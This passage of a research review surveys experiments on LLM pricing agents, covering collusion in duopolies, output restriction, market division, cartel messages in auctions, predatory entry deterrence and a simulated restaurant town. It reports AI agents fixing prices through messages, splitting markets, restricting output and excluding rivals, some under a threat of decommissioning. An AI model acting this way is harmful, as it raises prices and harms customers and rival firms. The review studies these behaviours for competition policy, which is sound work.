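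Planning ahead did not guarantee high prices either. PPO, which optimises total profit over many periods, ended in the competitive range in five of its seven pairings. The clearest exception was UCB, which gives extra weight to prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB programs paired with each other stayed at about 0.343.

How fast prices fell depended on what the algorithms could learn from each period. A *bandit learner* uses only the profit from the price it charged, so it has to try each of the other 20 prices to learn what they earn. A *full-information learner* also uses the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Two full-information learners reached the competitive range within 10,000 periods, while two bandit learners took between 100,000 and 10 million.

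### Two deployments of one model

Bichler and colleagues then put Google's Gemini 3 Flash into the same market, mainly in two deployments:

- The *raw-history agent* sets one price every period. It follows the deployment of Fish and colleagues, with the profit prompt, its own notes and a record of the last 100 periods that includes the rival's prices.
- The *summary agent* decides once every 25 periods and never sees the rival's price. It gets a table with one row for each price it has charged in the last 75 periods, showing how often it used that price, the average sales and profit, and the recent trend. It replies with a probability for each of the 21 prices, and the program draws the next 25 prices from them. Its prompt neutrally asks for prices that perform well.

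The summary agent is much cheaper to run, since it needs 80 calls to the model for 2,000 periods.

The two types of agent produced almost opposite outcomes when each played against a copy of itself. Two raw-history agents had an average market price of 0.322 over five runs of 300 periods, and the firms kept 85% of the gains from trade. Two summary agents ended at 0.113 in ten runs of 2,000 periods, and customers got 95% of the gains. A variant of the summary agent that used the profit prompt and decided every 50 periods also ended at 0.113. The prompt wording that led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits is therefore not enough to produce high prices.

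To find out which differences mattered, the researchers returned to the logit duopoly and changed the raw-history deployment one part at a time. Prices in the table are scaled so that 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, and each figure is the average of five runs.

| Change to the raw-history deployment | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Choose from 21 fixed prices | 1.09 |
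| Give probabilities for 21 fixed prices | 1.07 |
| Fixed prices, and a record of only 5 periods | 1.13 |
| Hide the rival's prices | 0.56 |
| Summarise the history | 0.53 |
| Summarise the history and hide the rival's prices | 0.31 |
| The same, with probabilities for fixed prices | 0.24 |
| The same, deciding every 50 periods | 0.14 |

The information the agent received made a large difference, much more than the form of its answer, which made little. Shortening the record to five periods did not lower prices, so the effect of a summary does not come from having less history. An agent that sees a raw record can watch its rival hold a price or follow an increase, which is harder to see in a table of the agent's own average profits. The result for hidden prices alone is uncertain because the five runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93.

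The agents' notes changed along with their prices. Between 96% and 99% of the notes discussed the rival when the agent saw raw history and rival prices. Only 3% to 6% did so when the agent saw a summary without rival prices.

### LLM agents against learning algorithms

A firm has a reason to adopt an LLM only if the LLM earns more than the pricing software it replaces. Bichler and colleagues matched the summary agent against three bandit learners and PPO, in ten runs of 2,000 periods per opponent. The agent took 71% to 72% of the two firms' total profit. It did so by undercutting its opponent, which it did in 57% to 60% of the final periods. Market prices ended between 0.142 and 0.173.

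These opponents need far more than 2,000 periods to settle. They were still trying prices well above cost, and the summary agent's typical price fell below theirs within a few hundred periods. The summary agent's advantage therefore comes from learning faster, and the experiment can't show that it would last.

The raw-history LLM agent also did well against slow learners, although the evidence is from single runs. It took 63% of the profit over 300 periods against a bandit learner called Exp3. But it earned only 29% against a full-information learner called coin betting, because coin betting kept its price one or two steps below the agent's high price. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both firms' prices fell to about 0.19.

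The LLM agent had an easier time with a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From period 3, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Tied sellers each get half of the customers, so the rule kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent kept matching it. Both reached the monopoly price in period 21 and stayed there. The rule contains nothing about cooperation, so high prices don't require two strategic sellers.

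### Anchoring and undercutting

To test mixed markets, Bichler and colleagues paired the raw-history LLM agent with a faster summary agent that decides every period. These markets did not settle halfway between the results each kind of agent produced separately.

When both agents could see the other's price, prices were low and unstable for about 45 periods and then rose to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged one step less otherwise. Each agent earned 130 when they tied, but when the summary agent undercut its rival, it earned 247 and the rival earned nothing. The summary agent ended up with 66% of the profit, and customers kept only 2% of the gains from trade.

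Accepting this was much better for the raw-history agent than a price war. It lost every third period but still earned about 87 per period on average, whereas two firms that both charge 0.126 earn 13 each.

In another run, the summary agent could not see its rival's price, so it could no longer set its own exactly one step lower. Higher prices kept selling, so it gradually raised its price while staying below its rival's. The raw-history agent repeatedly lost its customers, briefly undercut the summary agent to win them back, and then returned to a high price. The researchers call this pattern *anchor-and-harvest*, in which one firm holds or keeps restoring a high price and a lower-priced firm collects the customers. It resembles the price cycles of some petrol markets. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, and the summary agent earned 71% of the profit even though it had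 less information.

The type of agent that undercuts its rival varies. In one test, an agent that set a single price each period from a summary competed against the raw-history agent. The summary agent earned 86% of the profit when it could see its rival's prices and 25% when it couldn't. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, both agents stayed at the monopoly price and shared the profit when reasoning was off, but the raw-history agent took 96% at a medium reasoning setting.

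Adding a third firm sometimes ended the high prices. In all three markets that combined raw-history agents with fast summary agents, prices finished between 0.112 and 0.118. But prices averaged 0.26 in a market of three raw-history agents, and in a market of four, the agents charged 0.36 from period 74 onwards. Each of these mixed and larger markets ran only once, so the results show that such patterns can occur, but not how often they do or what adding a firm does on average.

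### A simple rule that copies the undercutting

The summary agent's success against the learning algorithms raises the question of how it chose its prices. Its notes alone can't settle this, so Bichler and colleagues built a surrogate, a small program that tries to reproduce the agent's choices. They call it downward-biased belief search. It gives each price a score:

$$S_k = v_k - 0.018\,f_k - 0.096\,\max(k-m,\,0)$$

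Here $k$ is the price in steps above cost, and $m$ is the price the agent charged most often in the last 25 periods. $v_k$ is the recent profit at price $k$ as a share of the monopoly profit, with most of the weight on the latest result. $f_k$ measures how often that price recently failed to sell anything. The last term penalizes only prices above $m$.

The program turns the scores into probabilities, so that prices with higher scores are more likely. It reserves about 18% of the probability for trying prices one to four steps above $m$. Finally, it blends the result with the agent's recent prices, which get a weight of 55% to 60%, because the agent tends to repeat what it did before.

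The downward bias comes from the formula's penalty for higher prices. A price one step higher that also wins every customer adds 0.05 to $v_k$, since 13 is 5% of 260, but the penalty for that step is 0.096. The higher price therefore scores lower even if it sells equally well, and only the occasional upward trials and the blending counter the drift. Two such programs push each other down towards cost, and one of them facing a slow learner moves below it. Neither result requires a program to predict what its rival will do.

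The researchers fitted one set of parameters to the agent's play against seven kinds of opponent and tested it on runs left out of the fitting. The surrogate predicted the agent's next set of probabilities only as well as assuming no change did, because the agent's average price moved by a full step in just 22% of decisions. In those decisions, the search part of the program did slightly better than assuming no change, with an average error of 10.2% of the price range against 12.1%.

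In a more demanding test, the surrogate played whole games in the agent's place. Its average price near the end differed from the agent's by 0.020, about one and a half steps, while the other rules tested differed by 0.033 to 0.074. The researchers had added the blending after an earlier version undercut too often, in 81% of late periods compared with the agent's 59%. They set its weight using only the one-step predictions, so the whole-game test was still fair.

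In the fitted surrogate, the summary agent's reluctance to go above the usual price explains much more than any extra aversion to prices that failed. The fitted penalty for failure is close to zero, even though 90% of the agent's notes mention failed prices. Failures still count because they lower a price's average profit. The notes helped in choosing what to include in the formula, but the fitting was needed to measure how much each part mattered.

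The model may still work differently internally from the surrogate. The surrogate also doesn't cover the raw-history agent, whose anchoring seems to depend on how it expects the rival to respond. The evidence for that anchoring is still the notes and the price records.

### Four model families in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) kept the deployment fixed and varied the model. Four firms compete in the logit market with the same quality, cost and price sensitivity as in the worked duopoly. With four sellers, the competitive price is lower than in the duopoly, at 1.33, and the monopoly price is higher, at 2.05. Undercutting is also more tempting. With 100 customers, a firm that drops its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 20 to 34.

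Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each ran with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The agents saw all four firms' prices for the last 20 periods and used a shortened version of the profit prompt. Lee tested eleven market compositions, running each one 20 times for 200 periods per run. In four compositions, a single model ran all the firms. In six, two models ran two firms each, and in one, each of the four models ran one firm.

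The table gives the profit gain, as Calvano and colleagues defined it, over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
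| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because its firms priced too high, not because they competed hard. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. The agents' plans in these runs contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices. Gemini's firms sometimes made a similar mistake. In 4 of its 20 runs, all four firms kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

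### Who raises the price and who profits

Gemini's presence raised prices the most in Lee's mixed markets, mainly because of its opening price. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher level, and Gemini's partners settled there too, except GPT, which never stopped adjusting its prices.

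Gemini earned less than the models it was paired with, except GPT. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, DeepSeek's profits rose 87% and Gemini's 59%. Across the six two-model markets, DeepSeek consistently earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one firm of each model, but in the figures for that market, Claude (16%) is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (12%).

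This fits an older theory of price leadership, in which the firm that sets a high price loses sales to followers just below it. The followers could keep undercutting the leaders because the leaders rarely responded. After period 30, when a rival first moved at least a cent below them, Gemini firms cut their own price in the next period 22% of the time, and Claude firms did so 18% of the time.

Retaliation kept prices high among the Q-learning programs, but these agents responded so weakly to price cuts that it is doubtful retaliation did so here. A cut would often have drawn no retaliation for at least one period, and prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents stopped experimenting. However, most of the undercuts were small, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a deep cut, which Lee did not force.

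Lee found large differences between models and concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but these differences come from one prompt and one deployment. Bichler and colleagues shifted a single Gemini model's prices from near the monopoly level to near the competitive level by changing its input.

### Does diversity restore competition?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, make the strongest case that it does. They ran the logit duopoly ten times per condition with an open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

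| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent can't see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| LLM and trained Q-learning program, no longer learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| LLM and trained Q-learning program, still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller LLM | 1.78 | 21% |

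The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Every kind of difference between the sellers except model size brought the price well below that of two patient agents.

When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, they charged 1.62. That is less than two patient agents charged, but only slightly below the average for the two matching pairs, about 1.64. This suggests that the price fell mostly because short-sighted agents tend to charge less, and that diversity itself had little effect.

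Theory gives a better reason to expect an effect when one seller can't see the other's prices. In the worked duopoly, permanent retaliation deters a cut when the discount factor is at least 0.39. If the rival notices a cut only half the time, the expected punishment is half as large and the threshold rises to 0.56. But the agents' stated discount factor of 0.95 is well above both thresholds, so this reasoning predicts the direction of the change without explaining why high prices broke down. Keppo and colleagues also didn't test two agents that both lacked the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unequal information from that of less information.

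The Q-learning results are the best evidence that diversity lowers prices, since two Q-learning programs can also sustain high prices with each other. But trained Q-learning programs also lose most of their profit gain when they meet new partners of their own kind, and need time to regain it. The runs with an LLM stopped after 1,000 periods, which is short for a program that learns over hundreds of thousands. The reported prices are also the lower of the two firms' final-period prices, which makes the outcomes look somewhat more competitive. Bichler and colleagues saw a similar drop with other algorithms. In the logit market, their raw-history agent had a price index of 0.36 against Exp3 and 0.04 against a full-information learner, compared with about 1 against a copy of itself.

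When Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, diversity lowered prices but did not restore competition. Two patient agents charged 2.31, while pairs with unequal patience charged 2.00 and pairs with unequal data charged 2.09. All three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925.

There is weaker evidence that mixing different models makes markets more competitive. The average profit gain was 31% in Lee's mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one firm of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, and customers there were almost as well off as at the competitive price. But that market included GPT, whose presence kept most markets from settling, and Lee did not test a mixture of the other three models. Two-model markets without GPT had an average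 gain of 66%, slightly above the 58% average for the same three models in single-model markets. According to Lee's summary, *Institutional AI* (2026) also found that pairs of models from different companies restricted Cournot competition about as much as pairs of the same model. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that unequal technology can even increase collusion among older pricing programs.

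The two October studies suggest that which sellers are in the market matters more than how many kinds there are. A single firm can keep prices high in a mixed market by holding its own price high, or bring them down by repeatedly undercutting. A regulator that only counted software suppliers would miss this effect and would fail to distinguish sellers that use the same model in different deployments. Lee also raises a problem for assigning liability, since the firm that led prices up may have gained the least, while the firm that gained the most may never have raised its price.

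## Experiments on output, cartels and driving out rivals

Firms also compete by choosing how much to make and which products to sell, and by trying to drive rivals out of the market. Experiments on these choices also test whether the threat of retaliation keeps prices high or the agents just stop looking for better options, which the pricing games did not settle.

### Output and investment

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), each firm decides every period how many units to produce and how much to invest in lowering its unit cost. An investment lasts one period and can't exceed 20% of the firm's starting profit. In the two-firm market, the price is 300 divided by total output. Each unit costs 1 to make with no investment and 0.50 with the maximum investment. At the competitive price of 1, each firm produces 150 units, invests 15 and makes a profit of 60.

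Total revenue in this market is always 300, because halving total output doubles the price. Joint profit therefore keeps rising as the firms cut output, so there is no monopoly price to use as an upper benchmark. If both firms halved their output to 75 units, the price would be 2 and each would earn 97.5. But one of them could then earn about 110 by raising its output to 137 units, which would leave the other with 54.

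The LLM agents saw the total output and price of every earlier period, along with their own decisions, costs and profits. GPT-4 faced three kinds of opponent.

| Opponent | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always makes the equilibrium choices | 3 | GPT-4 settled on the equilibrium choices every time, after 30 periods on average |
| A program that gives the best reply to last period's output | 3 | Price averaged 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 |
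| Another GPT-4 agent | 9 | Average prices from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive price |

GPT-4o, a newer model, reached the equilibrium in only two of three runs against each program.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the two GPT-4 agents restricted output deliberately. GPT-4 had played well against both programs. Its investment stayed fairly close to the maximum, which was the best choice throughout, while its output fell to as little as half the equilibrium level. Deshpande and Jacobson also calculated that output would have returned to equilibrium in about three steps if both agents had switched to best replies at any point.

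That calculation describes the game and is little evidence of how the agents behave. The success against the two programs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each agent's prompt listed its last output as 150 units, at a price of 1 and with the maximum investment. Those are the equilibrium values, so against a steady opponent the agent only had to return to where it began. Against a rival that makes 150 units, a firm that makes 120 instead of 150 loses less than 3% of its profit, so two agents could drift towards low output without either noticing much. Deshpande and Jacobson suggest that a threat or a kind of implicit trust holds output down, but they did not force one firm to expand and watch what the other did.

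In a larger market, five GPT-4 firms had equilibrium market shares from 5% to 35%. Over three runs, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive price. The four larger firms restricted their output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and more than doubled its profit. Deshpande and Jacobson call this free-riding, although much of the gain follows directly from the higher price. The smallest firm's equilibrium margin is only 0.05 per unit, so a 12% rise in price more than triples the margin even if the firm changes nothing.

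Prices were closer to the competitive level with five firms than in most two-firm runs, but the firms also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of firms. Keppo and colleagues kept the sellers identical in the logit pricing game. They found that prices exceeded the competitive level by 22% with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

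Deshpande and Jacobson also replaced the largest of the five firms with the best-reply program, and prices fell. When they replaced the two largest, prices fell almost to the competitive level. They present this as a model for regulation. To copy it, a regulator would have to know a firm's demand and costs well enough to calculate its best reply every period.

### Dividing a market between two firms

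Two sellers can also avoid competing by each selling a different product. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this over 50 rounds with two products and two firms that could not communicate. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output. In the main setting, one firm made the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

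In the one-round equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both prices are about 63, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. Either firm could then earn another 200 in a single round by selling 20 units of the other product, which would reduce its rival's earnings by 600.

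Lin and colleagues used two measures to detect such a division. The first is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a product equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The second is consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid, as a percentage of its level in the one-round equilibrium. In one run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 for both products and consumer surplus fell to 73%, compared with the 67% it would have reached under a complete joint monopoly.

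The researchers tested six models, pairing each only with itself. Many of them divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers. The two measures need to be read together, since a firm may drop a product simply because it is expensive to make. The researchers also suggested this in the prompt, where they wrote that a high cost could justify producing little or none of a product.

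Two findings suggest that cost differences don't fully explain why the agents divided the market. GPT-4.1 agents still divided it when the costs were 49 and 50, which leaves almost no efficiency to gain from specialising. Lin and colleagues also report that no firm returned to a market it had left, even though the prompt strongly encouraged agents to try changes of 15 to 20 units, close to the size of the profitable re-entry. They infer that the agents expected retaliation, but did not test this by forcing a firm back into the other's market. One GPT-4.1 agent's notes mention the possibility of retaliation.

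*Institutional AI* repeated this experiment with 90 runs per condition, across three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Half the runs without rules ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. In a third condition, a program checked market results against a public list of rules and imposed the listed penalties, which cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. As in Garra's experiment, the agents responded more clearly to lost profit than to a written warning or rule.

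### Sellers that can talk

The clearest evidence of cartels comes from experiments in which sellers can exchange messages. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes eight-round auctions in which LLMs act as the three buyers and three sellers. Traders submit sealed bids and asking prices, and each matched pair trades at the midpoint between the two. They may also send messages, though the prompt includes no suggestions for how to use them.

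Sellers used the messages to agree on minimum prices. In some games they also took turns from round to round asking slightly less than the others to secure the best trade. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and gave each agent an "illegality score" out of 10. Among the 13 models, the share of games with a score of at least 7 was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3 Beta.

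The messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices. The percentages are less reliable because they depend on one model's judgement, and some of the high scores went to sellers who had agreed a price with a buyer, which is closer to ordinary bargaining than to a cartel. The prompt also told agents that they were purely an execution algorithm and that risk checks happened elsewhere, which may have made them less careful. The post doesn't compare prices with and without messages, so it doesn't show how much the attempts at collusion raised them.

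Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Each could trade at most one lot per round for 30 rounds, and the price was again the midpoint of the matched bid and asking price. Ten sessions allowed messages between sellers and ten did not. A second model rated the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination. It ignored the messages so that sessions would not score higher just for including them. In further sessions, all with messages, the sellers also received a warning that a regulator was monitoring them, a threat from the chief executive to decommission any agent with poor margins, or both.

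| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and executive pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could send messages, their coordination scores rose and their asking prices became higher and more alike. Their profits did not rise, because buyers refused many of the offers. The averages imply roughly 80 trades per session without messages, 43 with them and 23 under executive pressure, out of a possible 150. Monitoring alone lowered prices, but it made no visible difference once the chief executive's threat was in the prompt.

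Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But any price between $80 and $100 balances supply and demand when there are equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, so a price of $96 is not enough to show collusion. The evidence for collusion has to come from the coordination scores and the messages.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether anyone would punish a seller for breaking such an arrangement. They copied a market in progress, forced one member to cheat in the copies, and compared what happened next. LLMs that had only been given a prompt reached cartel-like outcomes mostly by following rules that did not respond to the market, so usually no threat of punishment supported the high prices.

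Tran and Yu also trained small LLMs by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats whatever earned it more. Models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed rules that ignored rivals. Those trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its price cuts, but not to start the costly price war that would have deterred it, because they rarely tried one. The earlier studies lacked such a forced test, and its result counts against treating steady high prices, or the division of products in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, as proof that the threat of retaliation restrains the agents.

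### How predatory pricing pays

A price war can also be *predatory pricing*, in which a firm cuts its price until a rival leaves the market, then recovers the loss once it faces less competition. Suppose a firm earns 100 a month while it shares a market and would earn 160 alone. It cuts its price and earns only 20 a month for three months, after which the rival leaves. This costs the firm 3 × 80 = 240. It then earns an extra 60 a month, so it needs four months alone to break even, ignoring interest. The plan can lose money if the rival holds out for longer or a new one arrives within those four months.

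Low prices alone can't distinguish predatory pricing from ordinary competition. A predatory cut is worth making only because the rival is likely to leave, whereas each cut in an ordinary price war, like the one in the worked duopoly, is profitable even if the rival is certain to stay.

Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, turned this difference into a measure. Their benchmark is the profit a firm would earn in the equilibrium of the same market if no firm could leave. For a firm whose rival exits in round $\tau$,

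$$\text{predatory incentive} = -\sum_{t<\tau}\max(0,\;b_t-\pi_t)\;+\;\sum_{t\ge\tau}\max(0,\;\pi_t-b_t)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the firm's profit in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the benchmark. The first sum is the sacrifice and the second is the recovery. If the benchmark in the example above is 100 a month and the firm then has ten months alone, the result is −240 + 600 = 360.

A positive result does not by itself prove predation, because a firm that sacrificed nothing would also get one if its rival left for another reason and the firm's profits then rose. The two sums therefore have to be examined separately.

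### Learning programs that drive rivals out

Pieroth and colleagues applied the measure to three firms run by reinforcement-learning programs, which contain no language model. The firms compete for four rounds. A firm that charges less than the average price gains some of its rivals' demand in the next round, and a firm has to leave once its demand falls too low to cover its unit cost. Two firms have a unit cost of 0.80, while the third's ranges from 0.42 to 0.95. In all 1,200 training runs, the programs came close to a Nash equilibrium.

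The result depended on the third firm's cost. The third firm drove out both rivals when its cost advantage was very large, and one rival when the advantage was smaller. When costs were similar, all three firms stayed and the predatory incentive was zero. When the third firm's costs were much higher, the other two drove it out. In one example, the third firm had a cost of 0.51 and began by charging little more than that. One rival was gone by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. The surviving rival also had a positive predatory incentive, although the third firm had led the attack, so the measure can be positive for a firm that was only a bystander.

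The programs could not charge less than their own cost, so a legal test that looked only for prices below cost would have missed every one of these cases. Customers did not always end up worse off, because the early price cuts sometimes outweighed the later increases. That may be partly because the game was short, which left the survivors only a round or two to recover their losses.

### An LLM incumbent and its challengers

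Parekh's doctoral thesis, *The Role of Information and Algorithms in Digital Markets* (2025), includes a chapter written with Arina Nikandrova that tests whether LLMs would try to exclude rivals. GPT-4.1 runs both the incumbent firm and every potential entrant. The incumbent commits to an output first. A potential entrant sees that output, decides whether to enter, and then chooses its own. An entrant already in the market decides each period whether to stay, and also has a 10% chance of having to leave for unrelated reasons. GPT-4.1 is told to maximize long-run profit and sees the last 25 periods.

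In the main setting, the products are identical, units cost nothing to make and the price is 100 minus total output. The incumbent has a fixed cost of 300 per period. An entrant has a fixed cost of 150 per period and pays 450 once to enter. Without a rival, the incumbent earns the most, 2,200, by making 50 units. If it still makes 50 when a rival is present, the rival makes 25 and the incumbent's profit falls to 950. If the incumbent makes 75.5 units, a rival can at best break even, so Parekh counts any incumbent output within 10% of 75.5 as predatory.

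Each column of the table covers ten runs of 300 periods.

| Result | Entrant appears half the time | Entrant always appears |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory output when a rival is present | 82% | 93% |
| Output close to the best level when alone | 16% | 1% |
| Potential entrants that stayed out | 72% | 80% |
| Entrants that made a profit, first 100 periods | 40% | 20% |
| Entrants that made a profit, last 100 periods | 7% | 1% |

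The incumbent learned to hinder entrants, and it was more aggressive when new ones kept arriving. The theory predicts the reverse, because driving out one rival is worth less if another follows at once. Without the 10% chance of forced exit, seven of ten runs ended in predation and three in a shared market.

It is doubtful that this is predation in the two-stage sense. Parekh classified outputs by their size and did not calculate a sacrifice, and in this market there may not be one. The incumbent commits first, so if the rival leaves immediately, the incumbent sells all 75.5 units at a price of 24.5 and earns about 1,550, well above the 950 it would get from sharing. It sacrifices profit relative to sharing only if the rival stays and fights. That price is also far above the incumbent's average cost of about 4 per unit. The behaviour looks more like *limit pricing*, in which a firm produces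 more or charges less than a monopolist would so that entry isn't worthwhile.

Even as limit pricing, the incumbent's output was wastefully high. When alone, it averaged 63 units in one setting and 70 in the other, although about 51 would have been enough to make it unprofitable for a rival to enter for one period. At 70 units, the incumbent earns 1,800 instead of 2,200. In a single run with a prompt that asked for stable profits, the incumbent kept to 50 units until a rival entered, then raised its output to 55. It had the market to itself for 98% of the 100 periods. In another single run, in which the agents saw only the last three to five periods, the incumbent failed to keep rivals out consistently and cut its own output to about 30.

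Parekh also ran a version in which the two firms' products were only partial substitutes. There the incumbent would need to make about 151 units to drive a rival out, more than customers would take even at a price of zero, so its best choice is to make about 43 and share the market. It averaged 54 to 59 units when a rival was present. In the last 100 periods, about 60% of potential entrants stayed out, even though an entrant facing an incumbent that made 60 units could have earned about 1,075 in its first period, more than twice the cost of entering. In this version, the entrants' misjudgement protected the incumbent at least as much as the incumbent's own actions did.

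## Simulated towns with competing restaurants

In the small experiments, sellers could change little besides price or output, and a formula usually determined how customers responded. Restaurant owners also decide what to cook, whom to hire and how to advertise, and diners read reviews before choosing where to eat. *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this richer kind of competition, simulates a town in which GPT-4 plays both the owners and the customers.

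The town has two restaurants and 50 customers, and each run lasts 15 days. Both restaurants start with a fixed sum of money and pay rent and other costs every day. Each customer has an income, tastes, a state of health and a personality. One is diabetic, likes soups and stews, and needs low-sugar meals. Customers can't cook, so each must eat one meal a day at one of the restaurants. Customers chose a restaurant alone in nine runs and in groups in six.

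### One day in the town

Each day has five steps:

1. Each owner reads a daybook that lists its income, expenses, customer numbers and reviews, and sees the rival's menu and number of customers. It then plans changes.
2. The owner makes the changes through a management system. It can add, remove or reprice dishes, change what a dish costs to make, hire or fire chefs, adjust their pay, and rewrite the advertisement.
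3. Each customer sees both restaurants' average ratings, advertisements, menus and last ten reviews, then picks a restaurant and dishes and gives a reason.
4. Because an LLM can't taste food, the program calculates a quality score for each dish and gives it to the customer.
5. The customer writes a rating and a review, with an instruction not to just praise. The owner and the next day's customers read them.

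The quality score in step 4, where 1 is excellent, partly measures value for money, because the formula rewards a low price relative to cost. If a dish costs $8 to make and the owner cuts its price from $20 to $16, the ratio of cost to price rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the dish gets a better score although the food is the same.

The owners also have less initiative than the list of actions suggests. According to the documentation Microsoft published with the code, agents couldn't complete the management tasks from an opening instruction alone, so the program prompts them before each task. An owner that keeps revising its menu is responding to a daily prompt about it.

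### Imitation and differentiation

Zhao and colleagues found that in all 15 runs the owners copied each other and also tried to stand out. In one run, a restaurant added dishes with local ingredients on day 2 to appeal to health-conscious customers, and attracted many of them over the next two days. Its rival added local ingredients to some of its dishes on day 4 and introduced a "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl" on day 5. The first restaurant responded with an "American Fusion Bowl".

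Zhao and colleagues also measured how similar the two menus were each day and averaged the results over all the runs. Similarity stayed at about 36%. They call this a dynamic equilibrium, in which copying offsets the differences that new dishes create.

The sequence of bowls is better evidence for this than the flat average. Two menus written by the same model for the same cuisine would share a lot even if neither owner could see the other's, and their similarity might stay constant because neither menu changed much. An average over 15 runs can also hide pairs that converged and pairs that drifted apart. Runs in which the owners couldn't see each other's menus would show how much of the 36% comes from copying.

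The effect of the advertisements is even harder to isolate, because customers read them together with the menus and reviews. *Market-Bench* (2026) gives advertising a separate, measurable role in a simulated retail market. A program compares each seller's slogan with hidden descriptions of the buyers and uses the closeness of the match to determine which buyers see the seller.

### Better food or thinner margins

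Zhao and colleagues report that competition improved the food. The average dish score rose in at least one of the two restaurants in 13 of the 15 runs. From the first day to the last, scores rose by an average of 0.26 at one restaurant and 0.22 at the other.

The first figure is weak evidence because at least one of the two restaurants would improve in three-quarters of runs, or about 11 of 15, even if each score were as likely to fall as to rise. The average increases are more convincing, since 0.26 is a large change on a scale where 1 is excellent.

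Higher scores don't necessarily mean better cooking, because an owner can raise the ratio of cost to price by spending more on the dish or by charging less for it. Either way, the owner earns less per dollar of sales, so the result could equally mean that competition reduced profit margins, as the textbook Bertrand model predicts. At least one owner considered this ratio when it planned to raise the prices of popular dishes to pay for better ingredients "while keeping cost ratios reasonable for customer satisfaction".

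Zhao and colleagues didn't directly test the claim that competition caused the improvement, because they didn't run a town with a single restaurant. A lone owner would also have read reviews every day and answered the same daily prompts about its menu and chefs, and its scores might have risen just as much.

Such a comparison is more important because everyone in the town eats out every day. Two bad or overpriced restaurants would still serve 50 meals a day between them, so the simulation can show which restaurant customers prefer, but not whether they are satisfied with either. In the logit duopoly, by contrast, customers who dislike both offers buy nothing, which limits what the sellers can charge.

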